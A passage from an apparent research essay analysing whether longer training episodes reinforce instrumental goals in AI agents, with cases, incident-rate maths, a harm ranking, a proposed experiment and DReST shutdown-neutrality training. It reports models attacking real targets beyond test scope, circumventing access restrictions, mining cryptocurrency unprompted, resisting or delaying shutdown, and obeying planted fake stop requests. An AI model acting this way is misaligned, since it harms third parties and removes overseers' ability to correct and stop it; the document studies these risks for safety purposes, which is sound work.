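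Something similar happened when the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the challenge in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. These attacks were steps toward completing the challenge, so they also fall under access for the next step.

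Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. In each case, Claude was again gaining access for its next step. Claude also submitted a sensitive form on a real website. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department it might have information about a homicide. A false tip doesn't give an agent access, resources or protection, so it fits none of the four kinds.

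### Cryptocurrency mining during training

A better candidate for resource accumulation comes from the training of ROME, a model for coding and other multi-step work. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes that training, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. It then matched the alert times against its training records and found that the agent had started the commands that caused the traffic. The agent had diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining and opened a connection to an outside machine that could weaken human control over access to the server. The prompts had not asked for these actions, and the agent did not need them to complete its tasks.

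Cryptocurrency is a resource that an agent could use later, and an outside connection could help it keep its options open or stay in operation. *Let It Flow* calls these events "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. But the mining would be an instrumental goal in the sense used here only if it helped with something else, and it is hard to see what. ROME's programming tasks came with automatic tests, and cryptocurrency doesn't help code pass a test. Unless the agent could spend the money on its task, mining would have taken time and computing power without raising the reward, so training would have slightly discouraged it.

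The timing also gives little evidence that training strengthened the behavior. The alerts recurred intermittently across several runs with no clear pattern, whereas a rewarded behavior should become more common. The agent may have been trying out commands it had learned from text about compromised servers. Comparing the rewards of episodes with and without mining would help to settle this, but the description of the incidents includes neither that comparison nor a count of incidents. ROME therefore shows that an agent can start gathering resources unprompted during training, but not that reward or long episodes caused this.

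### Simulated businesses

In a simulated business, the developer has made money the score, so an agent that accumulates it is following its instructions. The accumulation is not evidence that the agent treats money as a means to other goals.

*Vending-Bench* (2025) began this line of tests with a single vending machine. Several longer simulations followed. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which agents run online shops and are scored on their accumulated balance, lists two that last a simulated year: Vending-Bench 2, which adds suppliers that work against the agent, and YC-Bench, which puts the agent in charge of a startup.

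Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, gave a single agent 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan for 180 simulated days. The agent chooses products, sets prices, orders stock and pays for each visit to refill a machine. Its instructions are to maximize its net assets at the end:

net assets = B + Σ cₖhₖ

B is the agent's cash, cₖ is the purchase price of one unit of product k, and hₖ is the number of unexpired units of k the agent holds. The table shows averages over three runs for each model. The last row shows results for a simple program that restocks by fixed rules.

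| Agent | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 3,950 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 670 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 2,118 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 1,013 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 517 |
| Rule-based program | 211 | 1,624 |

All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the fixed rules. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on. Shi and colleagues caution that conditions such as the weather also changed during the simulation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the agents' ability to learn. Still, most of these agents were not very good at accumulating resources over half a year, even when that was their whole task.

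The simulated half-year also took the models only about 500 to 4,000 tool calls, so the longest runs had roughly as many actions as the billing project. Because the agent has only 20 machines, extra money can't buy more capacity once those are well stocked. AutoVend therefore can't test the case where resources produce more resources, which is where the hypothesis should hold most strongly.

In one run, Kimi K3 built up stock in a way that resembles hoarding, though it seems more likely to have been copying its own earlier decision than preparing for future demand. Between days 136 and 169 it ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, including some it hadn't sold at all in that period. It already had 2,158 units of one product when it ordered 80 more. At the simulation's rent of 0.03 yuan per unit per day, storing the existing units cost about 65 yuan a day. The score counts unexpired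 stock at its purchase price, so buying too much barely lowers the score until the rent adds up or the stock expires. Other agents stored too little. Claude Sonnet 5.5's 20 machines were completely empty for a quarter of their combined days.

The original *Vending-Bench* contains a case that goes against continuity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrongly treated its orders as delivered and failed to work out why it couldn't restock. In this run of about 18 simulated days, it announced that it was closing the business, then complained about the fees the simulation kept charging. Staying in business would have earned it a higher score.

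Developers could also train agents in such simulations. StoreBench, one of the related environments Shi and colleagues list, is meant for both training and testing. Training on it would directly reward accumulating money, however long the task is. As in Marklund and colleagues' model, this could turn a means into an end, particularly if the agent later works on tasks where money should matter only for what it can buy.

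### The cases sorted by goal

The next table sorts the main cases. "Possible" means that an action fits the description but that its purpose is unclear.

| Case | Access for the next step | Resources stored for later | Options kept open | Operation protected | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Clear | Possible | No clear case | No clear case | Appeared in a model trained for long tasks |
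| Anthropic's seven test runs | Clear | No clear case | No clear case | No, some models tried to stop | Instructions to attack a fictional target, with real ones within reach |
| Anthropic's October cases | Clear | No clear case | No clear case | No clear case | Possible with the tools available |
| ROME | No | Possible | Possible | Possible | Appeared during training, with no sign that reward strengthened it |
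| AutoVend | Not relevant | Clear | Not measured | Not measured | Instructions to maximize net assets |
| *Vending-Bench* | Not relevant | Instructed | Not measured | No, the model tried to close its business | Instructions to run a business |

All three sets of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic include clear cases of access for the next step. The column for stored resources has one clear entry, and in that case the developers asked for the behavior. The last two columns contain only ROME's outside connection, whose purpose nobody has established. In a separate set of case studies, Anthropic describes models that act on their own motives against a user's instructions, including the motive of protecting another model. This protective motive is the closest example of continuity in these reports, but it concerns a different system's operation.

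The empty columns are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they look, because companies search their records for broken rules. An agent that makes a backup or writes careful notes for its next session is pursuing the goals in question, but it breaks no rule, so no incident is recorded. Developers also supply much of what a long-running agent would otherwise have to secure for itself. AutoVend's agents have a notebook that survives when the system shortens their conversation history, and the software that runs ROME keeps a to-do file across sessions.

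The number of long runs is also small. Even if Anthropic's seven runs were a random sample and none included an attempt to store resources, the true rate could be as high as 35% per run at the 95% confidence level. And an agent has little reason to store anything in a hacking challenge that ends when it finds a piece of data.

### Why longer runs have more incidents

OpenAI points out that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A longer run would have more incidents even if the agent's behavior didn't change at all. If each action has the same independent chance p of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident in n actions is

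1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table uses p = 0.1%.

| Actions in the run | Average number of incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,840 (the whole billing project) | 3.84 | 98% |

Suppose each action an agent takes has a 0.1% chance of causing an incident, and a company compares 1,000 runs of 10 actions with 10 runs of 1,000 actions. It would expect about 10 of the short runs and 6 of the long ones to include an incident. The share of runs with an incident would rise from about 1% to 63%, but both groups contain 10,000 actions and, on average, 10 incidents, so the rate per action is the better comparison.

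Even that rate can be misleading, because an agent can get around a restriction only when it meets one. Suppose an agent meets a restriction every 200 actions on short tasks and every 50 on long ones. If it gets around one in five, it will have four times as many incidents per action on the long tasks, even though it responds to restrictions the same way in both. To find out whether longer training changed the agent's habits, researchers need the rate per restriction encountered and the number of attempts the agent makes at each one.

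Published rates are based on very different sets of runs. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's first count, which found six runs with incidents among 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000. UK AISI's rate was 9 in 43, or 21%, with a confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. The two rates differ by a factor of almost 5,000. Anthropic's count covers many evaluations and several models, while UK AISI's covers repeated runs of one challenge by the model that Anthropic found most willing to attack. Anthropic's first count also missed one incident. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found the four known incidents, including the missed one, but no others as severe.

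The seven runs in those incidents were all long, which might suggest that long runs are riskier per hour. Checking this would require knowing how long the runs without incidents lasted.

A rate per response makes it easier to estimate the risk over longer runs. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented a restriction in less than 0.01% of responses. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and every response carried the same risk, the chance of at least one circumvention would be 9.5% in a run of 1,000 responses and 63% in a run of 10,000. A behavior that is very rare per response can therefore become likely over a week-long project even if the model has acquired no new goal.

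Tests that give several models the same scenarios control for opportunity much better. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models. In Anthropic's replications of its own incidents, however, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The time horizons METR measures grew over the same period, so a model's ability to do longer tasks doesn't by itself determine how often it crosses a boundary. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, which may explain part of the decline. To judge a training run, it therefore helps to know what the scoring penalizes as well as how long the tasks are.

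### Agents that lose their goal

The hypothesis predicts that agents on long tasks will keep their objectives. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) found that agents can also lose them. An agent managed a simulated investment fund with an assigned goal, such as making a profit or reducing the emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news stories and emails that pushed it toward the other goal, though none contained an instruction to switch.

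Arike and colleagues measured drift as how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. When the goal was profit and the prompt stated it without special emphasis, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across the four models. These agents drifted away from making money, so the drift wasn't a general pull toward resources. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree.

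In a second experiment, agents had to pursue one goal temporarily as a means to another. For example, an agent might have to make profits until the fund reached a certain size, then sell its polluting stocks and reduce emissions. This resembles the chest game with surplus keys, because the means stops being useful partway through. The longer the agents had pursued the temporary goal, the more they stuck to it afterward.

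No training took place during these runs, so reward couldn't have turned the temporary goal into an intrinsic one. Arike and colleagues link the drift to pattern-matching, which became stronger as the agent's context (the text it works from) grew longer. After many rounds of buying profitable stocks, the context is full of examples of such purchases, and the agent continues the pattern. Kimi K3's repeated orders may have the same explanation. An agent that keeps gathering resources late in a long run may therefore be repeating its earlier actions, so a test like the one with the surplus keys would have to start the agent with a fresh context.

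All four models in this study are from 2024, and newer ones probably hold their goals for longer. OpenAI's finding about instructions suggests that the problem still existed in 2026, but that training can reduce it. Developers of long-running agents have reason to train against it, because an agent that forgets its task partway through won't finish it. Longer tasks may therefore strengthen one part of continuity, remembering the objective, well before they strengthen any resistance to interruption.

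### Whether long runs fail consistently

An agent with a stable unwanted goal should fail in similar ways each time it attempts a task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models do this by giving them the same tasks at least 30 times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a coding agent's work has to pass one test. If the agent fails it every time, the error is 1 and all of it is bias. If it fails one time in ten, the error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is squared bias and 0.09 is variance, so the incoherence is 90%.

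Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts were also more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same task, although both had similar success rates, so the result probably isn't explained only by harder tasks taking longer. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were often less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

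They conclude that advanced AI systems on complex tasks will probably fail without pursuing any stable goal, more like industrial accidents than a planned seizure of power. This counts against the idea that longer tasks naturally produce steady pursuit of resources or survival. Small errors accumulate over a long run unless something corrects them. Averaging several attempts reduced the incoherence, but an agent usually can't repeat a real-world action and average the results.

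The finding has limits, some of which Hägele and colleagues point out. Their tasks had clear correct answers, and they believe the training objectives matched what the developers intended. Where a training objective is wrong, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve. A reward that favors unauthorized shortcuts or unlimited accumulation would be such an objective. They also measured models after training, so they didn't test whether training on longer tasks makes models more or less consistent.

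The measure also depends heavily on how common a behavior is. For an unwanted action that an agent either takes or doesn't take, the incoherence is 1 minus the rate. Mythos 5 took harmful actions in about 80% of Anthropic's replications, so its incoherence would be about 20%. The newer models' rate of 30% would mean 70% incoherence, and the 9 in 43 runs at UK AISI would mean 79%. But inconsistency between runs doesn't rule out sustained pursuit of an instrumental goal within a single run. One OpenAI model, for example, spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox.

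## Ranking the goals at each task length and revising the ranking as tasks grow

The incidents on long runs mostly involve an AI getting access it needs for its next step, so they aren't enough to rank the five goals. The ranking below relies mainly on the invented figures for effort and risk used to calculate the break-even lengths. It also draws on theory and observation where they exist.

Each row gives the agent's running time within one episode. A day is 24 hours, a week is 168, and "several months" is 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks without a break. The assumptions are that actions at the start get full credit for rewards at the end, that more work always earns more reward, and that the developer supplies no backups or spare capacity. Reinforcement counts as strong if the goal lets the agent do over 40% more work on average, moderate from 10% to 40%, and weak below 10%. "Discouraged"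 means the agent does less work as a result of the goal.

| Running time in one episode | Information | Tool competence | Resource accumulation | Option preservation | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | Moderate (calculation, observation) | Using tools: reinforced, size unknown (observation). Building them: discouraged (calculation) | Discouraged (calculation) | Discouraged (calculation) | Discouraged (calculation) |
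| One hour | Strong (calculation) | Moderate (calculation) | Discouraged (calculation) | Discouraged (calculation) | Discouraged (calculation) |
| One day | Strong (calculation) | Strong (calculation) | Weak (calculation) | Moderate (calculation) | Weak (calculation) |
| One week | Strong (calculation) | Strong (calculation) | Moderate (calculation) | Strong (calculation) | Moderate (calculation) |
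| Several months | Strong (calculation) | Strong (calculation) | Moderate (calculation) | Strong (calculation) | Strong (calculation) |
| No fixed end | Strong (calculation) | Strong (calculation) | Strong if resources produce more resources, otherwise moderate (theory, calculation) | Strong (theory, calculation) | Strong (theory, calculation) |

Observations support only two cells, both for ten-minute tasks. In those tasks, models searched more and checked their work more as training went on. The observations show the direction of the effect but not its size.

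### From one row to the next

When the task grows from ten minutes to an hour, the agent has enough time to write the script and benefit from it. Writing it takes all ten minutes of the shorter task, but increases the work done in an hour by 25%.

By 24 hours all five goals are worthwhile, though some only barely. The fallback database adds 26%, extra computing power 4% and protection against interruption 0.5%. A small change in the assumed costs would swap the last two, so their order in this row means little.

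Over a week, computing power adds 22% and protection adds 39%, because an unprotected agent now has a 29% chance of losing everything. Over 2,000 hours, that chance rises to 98%. Because the gain from computing power is capped at 25%, resource accumulation is the weakest of the five goals in the table's row for several months. The hypothesis groups resources, options and continuity together, but on these numbers only options and continuity, the two safeguards, overtake information and tools.

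Resources move up the ranking when they produce more resources, though in a task with no fixed end this depends on the discount factor. Such a task never reaches a final reward, so the developer has to give rewards along the way and would normally discount them. In the earlier example, where capacity grows by 10% an hour, postponing rewarded work to build capacity increases the total discounted reward only if the discount rate is below 10% an hour. If the agent acts every 30 seconds, γ = 0.99 is a discount rate of about 120% an hour, and the agent should never reinvest. With γ = 0.9999, the rate is about 1.2% an hour, and the agent should keep reinvesting until growth slows down.

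The lower rows also describe episodes that a developer can rarely afford to run. At this pace, a million actions cover about 50 week-long episodes but only four 2,000-hour episodes, and an agent can't learn much from four final rewards. Training would strengthen the habits in the last two rows only if the developer had a far larger budget or gave rewards during the episode.

The "discouraged" cells are the easiest to overturn because they are based on the assumption that getting resources or protection is slow. In Palisade's math test, one command was enough to prevent the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable of the thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

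Agents can also get access quickly in real training environments. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with significant additional restrictions. If those restrictions make agents take longer to get unauthorized access, they move resource accumulation back toward its 20-hour threshold.

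### Refusals to stop, counted per request

Some evidence on continuity now measures how often a behavior occurs per opportunity. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recorded agent runs, inserted a stop request at ten different points, and noted what the agent did next. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions with six wordings of the request, for 63,000 tests. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator.

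Models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. Some agents verified the signature and still put off stopping because they had unfinished work.

If agents keep going for the sake of the task, they should stop most readily when the task no longer matters. One of the six requests told the agent that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use its changes. In all three settings, agents failed to comply with this request least often. In the developer sessions, they failed to comply 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. Similarly, Gemini always complied once it had submitted its math answers, although a cancellation also gives the agent a clearer reason to stop.

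The evidence is less clear on whether agents resist more as a run goes on. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end, and agents claimed to be nearly finished in more of the later refusals. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% around the middle, then fell to 1.9%. Positions in the run are measured in messages, not hours, so these results are only weak evidence about the effect of task length itself.

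Doubt about who is asking explains part of the behavior. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Claude Fable 5's non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23.0%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. In 77% of the non-compliant responses without the check, the agent carried on without registering a refusal, so a monitor that detects only explicit refusals would have missed most cases.

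### A separate ranking by harm

The goal that training strengthens most is not necessarily the most dangerous. There seems to be no published ranking of the five goals by potential harm, so the order below is a judgement of how much harm the worst realistic form of each could do.

| Rank | Goal | Harmful form | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continuity | Disabling a shutdown or secretly copying itself | People lose the means of correcting everything else the agent does |
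| 2 | Resource accumulation | Taking money, computing power or access from others | The harm grows with the amount taken, and the agent can use it for any purpose |
| 3 | Tool competence | Breaking into outside systems | One run can do serious damage, but people can still stop it |
| 4 | Option preservation | Keeping hidden access open | It mainly makes other harms harder to undo |
| 5 | Information | Reading private data | The harm depends largely on what the agent does with the data |

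Tool competence would probably rank first by damage done so far, because the break-ins of 2026 depended on hacking skill and not on stored resources or resistance to shutdown.

Resources rank so high partly because Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents will accumulate them "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad replies that even avoiding shutdown would lead to catastrophe only if agents saw completely disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. This is a good reason not to read the first two ranks as predictions, but it doesn't change the order much, because an agent that blocks its own shutdown is harder to correct even when the stakes are small.

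Too little continuity can also be harmful, because anyone who can edit a data file could sabotage an agent that stops too easily. Biyani and colleagues hid a fake request to stop in files and query results that agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had seldom ignored a genuine request, stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones. Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none.

### Three ways the tasks could grow

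Suppose first that training episodes keep pace with METR's time horizon. Faisal reported that the latest horizon is about 40 hours of human work, or one work week, and that it doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year, to about 400 hours. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would run for 8 hours on a 40-hour task now and 80 hours on a 400-hour task in a year.

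The time horizon for delegated work starts out much shorter. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that from March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents working without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that pace, it would reach about 12 hours in another year.

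Two data points are very few for drawing a curve. Employees changed what they delegated, so better choices of task may explain some of the rise. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. A person who steps in can also grant a quota or restart a crashed job, so the agent has less reason to secure quota or restarts for itself.

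In the third case, training episodes stay short, but people run the agents for longer. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which trains coding agents to fix bugs, limits each attempt to 131,072 tokens. If an action and its output take about 1,000 tokens, that allows about 130 actions, or a little over an hour at one action every 30 seconds.

Developers have reasons to keep such limits. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), allowing more steps per attempt stopped improving the reward after a certain point, while each training step kept requiring more resources. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) compared web agents trained with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The longer limits made learning slower and noisier. They improved results on a complex site that the agent had to explore, but made little difference on a simpler one.

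Agent use is growing quickly. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI, but much of this came from running several agents at once.

The next table converts all three cases to running time and applies the invented thresholds.

| Case | Episode length now | Episode length in a year | Goals past their thresholds in a year |
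|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes follow METR's time horizon | 8 hours | 80 hours | All five |
| Episodes follow delegated work | 27 minutes | 2.3 hours | Information, tool competence |
| Episodes stay under a fixed limit | 1.1 hours | 1.1 hours | Information, tool competence |

In the first case, a fallback is already worthwhile, and resource accumulation and continuity pass their thresholds within about six months. By the end of the year, resource accumulation adds 19% and continuity adds 16%, which is moderate reinforcement. In the other two cases, the agent never has time for either goal.

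Information and tool competence increase reward in all three cases, as do forbidden shortcuts that take only a minute, whichever goal they serve. The prediction that longer tasks will strengthen slow, deliberate resource gathering or self-protection holds only in the first case.

Scoring details can matter as much as any of this. *Arctic-SWE* gives 1 for a fix that passes the tests, 0 for an honest failure and −1 for an attempt that ends in a malformed tool call. The penalty strengthens basic tool competence at any task length.

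### Errors that distort the ranking

Four mistakes make resources, options or continuity look more strongly reinforced than they are:

- Reading human hours as the reward horizon overstates all three. In the billing project, it replaces 50 minutes with 160 hours, and five goals pass their thresholds where only two should.
- Counting incidents per run makes longer tasks look worse even if the agent behaves the same way at every opportunity.
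- Treating a bounded task as open-ended mainly overstates resource accumulation.
- Ignoring what the developer supplies overstates resource accumulation if the environment has spare capacity, and the other two if it makes its own backups.

These mistakes are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. Other errors go in the opposite direction. Someone who overlooks a password in a file, or a command that lifts a quota, will underestimate resource accumulation on short tasks. Incident reports also understate option preservation and continuity because they leave out permitted backups and notes.

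### A controlled test

A good test would give agents the same work and vary only how far back training credits their actions for an outcome. Comparing an agent trained on ten-minute fixes with one trained on month-long projects wouldn't settle the question, because the work would differ too.

Researchers could start by training several copies of one model on the same projects, each divided into 20 pieces. For every copy, files, quotas and notes would carry over from piece to piece, and the scoring and total number of actions would be the same. In one group, each piece would be a separate episode, so an action would get credit only for its own piece. In the other group, the whole project would be one episode, so an action would also get credit for all the later pieces.

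The environment would offer spare quota, a fallback, a way to save notes, or a command that delays a shutdown at random points. Some offers would help within the same piece, and others only several pieces later. The researchers would compare the share of offers that each group accepts. Distinguishing a 5% acceptance rate from a 10% rate with 80% power takes about 430 independent offers per group. Each group also needs several separately trained copies, because a single training run may be unusual by chance.

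If the hypothesis is right, the groups should behave alike when an offer helps immediately and differ when it helps later. The last step would be to make extra quota useless by starting each copy on a new project, in a fresh context, with more quota than the work could ever use, and saying so in the instructions. Copies that still collected quota more often than the original model would have kept the habit after it stopped being useful.

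Two studies from October 2026 resemble parts of this design. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained at horizons from 4K to 16K. Agents trained at 4K gave up too early, while those trained at about 12K persisted productively. Those trained at 16K recovered best from setbacks but also kept working on problems they had already solved. In one task, the agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting issue and broke the script trying to fix it. On another task, the 8K model succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, averaging 13.0 rounds of interaction, while the 16K model succeeded in 3 of 8, averaging 23.1.

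Eight attempts are too few to establish a difference in success, but the pattern is much like the one with the surplus keys. Training at a long horizon made the agents more persistent, and they persisted even where it no longer helped. The comparison doesn't measure resource gathering or resistance to shutdown.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) changes the reward more cleanly. A model trained only on the final outcome behaved most like the optimal long-run plan. A second model, rewarded for immediate progress at every step, behaved most like a short-sighted rule. A third was also rewarded at every step, but its reward was designed to leave the best long-run plan unchanged, and the model stayed close to that plan. Frequent rewards therefore make training short-sighted only if the agent can earn more of them by accepting a worse final result.

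### Training agents to be neutral about running time

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore and a co-author of *ShutdownMod*, has worked on a way to weaken continuity directly. He starts from a theorem, which Thorstad sets out, about an agent that can affect whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under six assumptions about its preferences and planning, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects with one. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button itself. Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between running for a short time and a long time, but still do good work in whatever time they have.

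The training method is known as DReST. The agent faces the same task several times in a row and can choose, for example, between a short run and a long one. In simplified form, each attempt earns

λⁿ × c/m,

where c is what the agent achieves, m is the most it could have achieved in a run of that length, n is how often it has already chosen that length in the series, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by m means that a perfect short run earns as much as a perfect long one. The factor λⁿ reduces the reward for choosing the same length again. With λ = 0.9 and ten perfect attempts, an agent that always chooses the long run earns about 6.5, while one that chooses each length five times earns about 8.2.

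Thorstad reports that Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents this way in gridworlds in 2026, and that the agents chose between running times almost at random and did nearly as well as possible within each running time.

Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance too much. For example, on projects like the billing one, an agent that chose at random between stopping after 2 hours and working for all 32 would finish only half of them. Safety may also not require neutrality. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but it drops the food when asked. An agent could similarly prefer to keep working and still stop on request.

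Making an agent neutral about how long it runs also does little to weaken the other goals. DReST still rewards the agent for achieving as much as it can in a run of a given length, so information, tools and extra computing power remain as useful within that run as they were before.
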